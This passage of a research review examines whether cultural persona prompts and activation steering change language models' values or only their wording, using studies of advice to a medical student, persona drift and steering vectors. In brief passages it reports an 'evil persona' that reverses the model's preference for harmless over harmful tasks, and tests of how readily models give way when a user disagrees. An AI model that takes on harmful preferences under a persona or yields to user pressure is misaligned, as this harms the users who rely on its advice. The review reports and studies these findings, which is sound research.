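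The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 4.6's confrontation rate was 19.3% in native-language generation and 30.4% with a persona. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o had gaps of 7.4 and 5.4 points. The five open models had small gaps, and two of them were slightly less confrontational with a persona. The three commercial models account for more than four-fifths of the overall difference, so the average is a poor predictor of what an open model would do.

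The gap was smallest for questions about work (0.9 points) and larger for those about family (4.5) and relationships (5.4). The choice of method would therefore matter more to a student asking about her parents than to one asking about a colleague.

### Warmer words, less guidance

Advice written with the persona also contained more positive words and more words about helping, belonging and other people than native-language advice did. But GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the persona advice as less attentive to the other person's feelings and less concrete.

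In Won and Hu's opening example, someone's boyfriend always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's reply in Korean explains the hurt and expresses hope that he won't take the feedback as an attack. When the model is asked to answer as a Korean person, its reply has no warm words and demands that he take responsibility and stop defending himself.

The judge also scored eight kinds of practical guidance, such as planning what to do, solving problems and thinking through consequences. Compared with the English advice, the combined score fell by 0.54 standardised units in native-language generation and by 0.98 with a persona. So both methods lost guidance, and the persona lost nearly twice as much. But this finding applies mainly to some of the models:

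| Model | Change with native-language generation | Change with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.46 | −0.51 |
| GPT-4o | −0.34 | −1.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.75 | −1.39 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −0.57 | −1.08 |

The difference between the methods almost disappears for GPT-5.5 and reverses for Claude. Both models are newer and stronger than GPT-4o, so the loss of guidance may no longer be much of a problem in the leading models. The difference in recommended actions remains, however, and was largest for these two models.

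Length may explain part of the loss. In the German and Dutch examples that Won and Hu print, the persona's reply is shorter, which leaves less room for practical steps. The German example also raises doubts about the scores. A husband asks what to do about a wife who keeps changing their plans. The persona suggests that the couple agree to settle plans 24 to 48 hours ahead, while the reply written in German recommends a calm conversation about the pattern. The judge scored the German-language reply higher for planning, although many readers would find the persona's suggestion easier to act on.

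A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored a sample of the replies, and its scores matched the direction of 12 of the 13 differences in style and guidance. The differences are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but both judges are language models and could share a bias. The counts of warm words compare text that a model wrote in English with text that it translated into English, and translation may remove some of the warmth.

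The recommended actions don't depend on a judge, but they may not match the written advice. The models chose an action in a separate task, and the instruction to choose was in English in every condition, so a model could write a gentle letter in Korean and still pick "Confrontation" from the list.

Won and Hu didn't check either method against real speakers, which is the study's main limitation. The 34% measures how well the persona imitates the same models working in another language, not how well it represents Koreans or Arabs, who might be closer to the persona, to the native-language advice or to neither. The questions also came from an English-language forum, so they may not be the ones Koreans would ask. To find out which method is closer, researchers would have to ask people in Seoul or Cairo to choose among the same three actions, ideally for problems that people there had described.

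## Whether steering changes a model's dispositions or only its wording

Even if people in Seoul did rate the persona's advice, their ratings wouldn't show whether the prompt had changed the model's disposition, which is a stable pattern in what it would recommend across questions, wordings and formats. Suppose a model advises the medical student to turn down her place, but advises her to accept it when a persona prompt tells it to answer as a Korean. With the prompt in place, the model might advise as if it had different values, or it might only produce a few answers that sound Korean. Any change in disposition would last only as long as the prompt is in place, because a prompt doesn't alter the model's weights.

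Researchers can tell these apart by looking beyond the one answer:

| Test | What to check in the student's case |
|---|---|
| New questions | Does the model also give family more weight in dilemmas about marriage, money or ageing parents? |
| Rewording | Does "You grew up in Korea" have the same effect as "You are a native Korean speaker"? |
| Recommendations | Does it advise her to accept the place, or only rate family duty higher in a survey? |
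| Long conversations | Does it give the same advice after thirty messages? |
| Internal activity | Does the prompt change the processing that leads to the choice? |

A persona could pass every test and still be a poor imitation of Koreans, since a model can stick consistently to a caricature.

### New questions and new wordings

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, ran the most detailed test of new questions and new wordings. They asked a model the same question under two persona prompts that differed in one attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and made it choose between answers A and B. The persona effect $d$ is the change in the log odds of answer A:

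$$d = \ln\frac{P_1(A)}{P_1(B)} - \ln\frac{P_2(A)}{P_2(B)}$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the model's probabilities under the two prompts. If the model gives A a probability of 0.8 with the risk-tolerant persona, the log odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If it gives A and B 0.5 each with the cautious persona, the log odds are 0, so the persona effect is 1.39.

The researchers measured 57 attributes, from age and gender to values and daily habits, in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and the same model after some or all of its post-training. An attribute's gain is its persona effect in the later version divided by its persona effect in the base model. For example, if an attribute shifts the log odds by 0.5 in the base model and by 1.0 in the later version, its gain is 2.

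The simplest prediction uses one gain for everything, as if training only turned all persona effects up or down together. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a set of 171 gains, one for each attribute in each of three kinds of question: opinions, decisions and social judgements. They fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, scoring the predictions $\hat{d}$ against the measured effects $d$:

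$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (d - \hat{d})^2}{\sum d^2}$$

The actual formula also weights the questions and attributes. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. On questions left out of the fitting, a single gain scored between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the pair. Separate gains raised the score in six of the seven pairs, but the largest improvement was only 0.031, for the Allen Institute's OLMo-3. Only the improvements for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

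Persona effects were therefore fairly predictable on new questions, but each prediction started from the base model's measured effect on the same question. The experiment tested whether training changes persona effects in a regular way. It didn't test whether a persona that favours the family in a question about careers will also favour it in one about marriage, which is what matters for the student.

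The gains also rarely transferred from one pair to another. When Zhou and colleagues applied one pair's gains to another, adjusting only their overall size, in 40 of 42 cases the predictions were worse than those from a single gain, and in 29 they were significantly worse. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. For OLMo-3, gains from other models with the flexible adjustment added only 0.002 to the score on average, compared with 0.031 for its own gains.

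Rewording the prompt also changed the gains. In all six pairs tested, gains refitted to the new wording predicted the effects significantly better than the old gains did, even after the old gains' overall size was adjusted. But the old gains often remained useful when the prompt's examples changed, or when the country context changed in a separate test of 16 psychological attributes. A researcher who has measured a persona's effects with one prompt can't assume they will have the same relative sizes with another, even in the same model.

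The direction of an effect may be more robust than its size. Won and Hu tried two other versions of their native-speaker prompt on two models, adding that the speaker "grew up using" the language or "currently uses" it. With all three versions, the models chose confrontation more often, and redirection less often, than when they worked in the language itself. But the size and statistical significance of the difference changed with the wording.

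Adding other details to a persona can also nearly erase a trait's effect. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a single trait into a full personal profile, the base models' responses to it were only 2 to 10% as large as when the trait stood alone. The researchers caution that the profile's length or the trait's position could also explain the drop. The student's message would contain many details about her parents, the fees and her own wishes, so a one-line persona might affect the advice less than it affects the answer to a bare survey question.

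A model can respond strongly to a persona without responding accurately. In a comparison with American survey data, the models correctly predicted which of two groups would agree more only 57 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time.

These results don't show how a frontier model would behave, because the models tested are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models might apply a persona more consistently when a question is reworded, or they might react more to small differences in wording. The researchers also measured the probability of a single letter, which can differ from what a model recommends in several paragraphs. All the questions were constructed for the study, and the human comparison covered only the United States.

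### What a model states and what it does

A persona could also change a model's survey answers without changing its advice. The best evidence on this concerns personality. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be agreeable or self-controlled, then gave them personality questionnaires and a related task. Models told to be agreeable answered moral dilemmas before and after hearing that the user disagreed, which showed how readily they gave way. Models told to be self-controlled played a card game in which turning over more cards meant taking more risk.

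The questionnaire answers clearly showed which persona a model had been given, but its behaviour in the tasks mostly didn't. A model given the agreeable persona described itself as much more agreeable but didn't reliably give way more often. Han and colleagues conclude that persona prompts shape a model's outputs but not its dispositions.

That may be too much to expect of personality questionnaires. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20, so a weak link in models is not surprising. To address this, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a second study by several of the same researchers, asked 11 models about the behaviour it was about to test, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a game. Answers to such questions predict people's behaviour much better (a correlation of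 about 0.47).

The models' answers also predicted their behaviour when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, with an average correlation of 0.40 across the tasks on risk, honesty and giving way to others. In separate conversations, the correlation for giving way fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Some of the apparent consistency evidently came from the model's earlier answers still being in the conversation.

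The researchers then gave the models 30 character descriptions. These made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they didn't restore the link between self-descriptions and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which had kept a strong link, the character descriptions weakened it.

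Neither study tested cultural values. The nearest evidence is in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which compared GPT-4o-mini's stated position on 56 values with the actions it chose in scenarios set in twelve countries. Most of the gaps between the two were small, but the exceptions included "Independent" and "Choosing Own Goals", the values most at stake in the student's decision. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may differ.

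Won and Hu directly recorded which actions models recommended and found that a native-speaker persona changed them, though less than working in the language did. They didn't give the models a values survey. No study seems to have given a model a cultural persona, measured how far its survey answers moved, and then checked whether it recommended something different in its written advice.

### Long conversations

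The studies of cultural personas mostly score a single reply, but a student arguing about her future might send dozens of messages, and personas tend to fade in long conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the persona prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text as the conversation grows, so it has less influence on each new reply.

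*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed personas for 100 turns in models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Sarcastic personas became less hostile, especially in the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, and cold personas became warmer in all three. Each model moved towards the way it behaved without a persona, so the changes weren't random.

If cultural personas fade in the same way, the student might get family-centred advice in the first reply and the model's default advice by the thirtieth. Nobody seems to have tested this. Tone may also fade faster than values, because post-training heavily reinforces friendliness.

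The default may also shift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that separates the usual assistant from other characters. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant when coding or writing and moved furthest from it in discussions that resembled therapy or philosophy. Requests for personal advice can easily turn into either kind of discussion. The experiment tracked internal activity, not values, so it can't show whether the advice changes. But it is a reason to doubt that a default measured from single messages holds throughout a long, emotional conversation.

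### Steering the model from inside

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly, without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at chosen layers.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, made steering vectors for the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They first had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the ten survey questions behind the map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. The question about the importance of religion, for example, becomes a choice between supporting and opposing a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The score is the probability the model assigns to the secular or self-expressive option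 relative to the other. Because the model doesn't have to write an answer, this avoids most of the problem of refusals.

To make a vector for one axis, the researchers ran each training dilemma through the model twice, once with the option from each end of the axis. They recorded the activations at layer $\ell$ both times, subtracted one set from the other, and averaged the differences over all $n$ dilemmas:

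$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a^{+}_{i,\ell} - a^{-}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

The plus sign marks the secular or self-expressive option. Because the topic of each dilemma is the same in both runs, subtracting should remove most of it and leave what distinguishes the two ends of the axis. When the model reads a new dilemma, the researchers add the vector to its activations $h_\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

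The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. A negative value steers the model in the opposite direction. Increasing the strength beyond about 0.5 to 0.6 barely moved the models any further.

The team tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and tried to move them towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They compared a prompt that named only the country, a profile based on the country's average survey answers, and the profile combined with a steering vector. The distances from India on the map were:

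| Model | Default | Country named | Survey profile | Profile and steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |

Naming the country produced a significant improvement in only one of the 12 combinations of model and country, while combining the profile with a vector did so in 11. The exception was Gemma with Denmark, where the profile alone reduced the distance from 2.14 to 1.19, but adding the vector raised it to 1.63.

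These results are less impressive than they look in the table, because the researchers chose the vector's strength separately for each country to bring the model as close as possible to that country's position. They chose it using training dilemmas, and the steering still worked on new dilemmas of the same kind. But a vector that can move a model along a line will usually bring it closer to a chosen target, whether or not the model represents anything specifically Indian.

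The profiles probably also contain an error. They describe the average Dane as "not very happy" and the average Mexican as "not at all happy", although surveys regularly find both populations happier than most. The researchers may have read the happiness scale backwards. If so, a model that followed the profile would shift its answer to that item in the wrong direction.

The dilemmas are also an imperfect substitute for the survey. Dang and colleagues gave both to 65 Vietnamese people and found that the answers were significantly correlated on six of the ten topics, though on one of the six, trust in other people, the correlation was negative.

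### When one value moves another

The vectors didn't move one axis at a time. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it by dividing the movement along the unintended axis by the movement along the intended one:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{intended}}|}$$

With vectors alone, $E$ was between 0.72 and 0.81. Gemma's $E$ was 0.77, so moving it one unit towards survival values would also move it 0.77 units along the axis between traditional and secular values. A developer who wanted advice that gave more weight to the student's family could therefore also get advice that gave more weight to religion. Adding the survey profile reduced $E$ to between 0.53 and 0.74.

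The researchers note that the two axes are also correlated across countries (0.474), so the models may have learned a real connection between the values. That is plausible, but the connection looks stronger in the models. If the axes had equal spreads, a correlation of 0.474 would correspond to a change of only about half a unit on one axis for each unit on the other. The vectors may partly represent something broader, such as a preference for whichever option sounds more liberal.

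The experiment shows that small models contain internal directions that influence how they choose between values on new dilemmas. It's less clear that persona prompts work through the same directions. When the researchers recomputed the vectors with the survey profile already in the prompt, steering moved Llama and Gemma to much the same positions as before, and only Qwen's path differed noticeably between countries.

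Steering may also work less well on written advice than on a choice between two lettered answers. *YaPO* (2026) compared several cultural steering methods on open-ended answers in Portuguese and Arabic. Simple averaging, the approach Dang and colleagues used, made the Portuguese answers substantially worse, possibly because pushing all the text in one direction suppresses cultural detail. A method that learns its steering vectors raised the average score for Arabic answers from 2.97 to 3.37 out of 10 when the question had no explicit cultural cue.

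### One preference direction under every persona

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, May 2026) found stronger signs that a persona can change more than wording, though its personas weren't cultural. The researchers repeatedly made Google's Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to do, such as a maths problem or a piece of fiction, and calculated from these choices how strongly it preferred each task. They then found a direction in the model's activations that predicted these preferences, and it also predicted preferences for new tasks well (a correlation of 0.87).

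The researchers had found the direction using only the default assistant, but it also worked for other characters. One was an evil persona whose preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). The direction's predictions correlated with the evil persona's preferences at 0.24, even though it should have predicted them badly if it encoded only what the assistant likes. It scored harmless tasks above harmful ones under the assistant, but this order reversed under the evil persona.

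The researchers also used the direction to steer the model's choices between two tasks, adding it to the activations for one task's text and subtracting it from those for the other. Across six personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time when steered most strongly against it and about 95% of the time when steered most strongly towards it. A persona therefore seems to change which options the model internally represents as preferable, but not the mechanism the model uses to choose between them.

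Gilg and colleagues' steering could make a model playing an evil character choose a harmless task over a harmful one, against its instructions. They use this result to answer the objection that the direction tracks compliance. On that view, the model might represent harmful tasks as what the prompt asks for, and not as what the character prefers. If the direction only strengthened obedience to the persona prompt, steering should have pushed the character towards the harmful task every time. Steering also changed the behaviour of the default assistant, which had no persona prompt to obey.

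Those are good replies to the simplest version of the objection, but the researchers concede that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on following instructions or on drawing the model's attention to one of the tasks. Adding the direction to a task's text might mark that task as the one to do next without making it seem better. The reversal under the evil persona is harder to explain that way, since it occurred without steering.

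The result may also be specific to Gemma, since steering along the equivalent direction in the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B didn't produce a similar swing. And a preference between maths and fiction is about what the model itself does, rather than what it advises someone else to do. Nobody appears to have tested whether a Korean persona changes how a model internally evaluates accepting a place at medical school.

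### Rival views of a model's character

Researchers disagree about what any of these experiments could reveal. One view is that post-training creates a fairly stable assistant character, which persists beneath whatever role a prompt assigns. This fits the way models given sarcastic or cold personas return to their usual manner. It would also explain why models asked to answer as Indians gave survey answers closer to German than to Indian opinion. On this view, a cultural persona is mostly a performance, and the assistant's values will show wherever the role doesn't specify an answer.

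A persona could fade simply because the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, so fading does not by itself show that the model is returning to an underlying character. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences underlying all their personas and found no clear evidence of one.

On the main alternative view, the assistant is one of many characters a model can imitate, and the context determines which one it plays. Post-training makes the assistant the usual choice, and a persona prompt selects a different one. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) traces the idea that models enact characters to work by Shanahan and colleagues. Some versions of this view add that developers never fully defined the assistant, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text.

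The reversal of preferences under the evil persona fits this view well. If the view is right, a Korean persona could have real dispositions as long as the prompt selects it, and asking whether the model "really" holds those values would be a mistake. The evidence on personality fits less well, because a newly selected character should behave in keeping with its self-description, and most of the models didn't. Defenders of the view could reply that a short description selects only a vague character, which says it is agreeable but has no settled way of responding to disagreement.

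Others doubt that models have stable values at all. Format changes that reverse a model's survey answers support this view, as do experiments with irrelevant context. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, unrelated stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral dilemmas. In dilemmas with no clear right answer, the stories changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect. However, most of the models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the one large commercial model in the study.

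Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In 1968 Walter Mischel challenged the assumption that stable traits explain behaviour across different situations, and *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) applies his challenge to models. Later experiments on people seemed to support Mischel. Shaw and colleagues mention one in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and another in which the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Critics questioned the experiments or argued that traits had always included sensitivity to circumstances.

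An influential compromise came from William Fleeson, who described a trait as a distribution of behaviour. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), he found that the same person often varies more from one moment to the next than people differ from each other. People still have their own typical levels, around which they vary. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) expresses the idea as a sum:

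$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the behaviour, $\tau$ is the person's stable level, $s(X)$ is their response to the situation $X$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

Applied to models, this makes the doubt about stable values less all-or-nothing, because a model's advice could vary a good deal with wording and context and still have a typical level. The lean towards self-expression looks like such a level, since it appears across many models and prompts. A steering method would then change a disposition if it moved the typical level, $\tau$, so that the advice shifted on average across many situations. A method that affected only $s(X)$ for one prompt would change that answer but not the disposition.

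The comparison with people is imperfect, because a person carries memories and habits from one situation to the next, while a model often starts each conversation afresh. But researchers can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, which psychologists can't do with people. They could send the student's problem to a model with and without a Korean persona, in many wordings and at different points in long conversations, sometimes after the irrelevant story about the foul smell. If the model keeps a stable assistant character while playing the role, its recommendations should drift back towards the default, even when researchers keep repeating the persona prompt. If the prompt selects a different character, the recommendations should stay different for as long as the prompt is in force. And if the model has no stable values, the story should change the advice about as much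 as the persona does.
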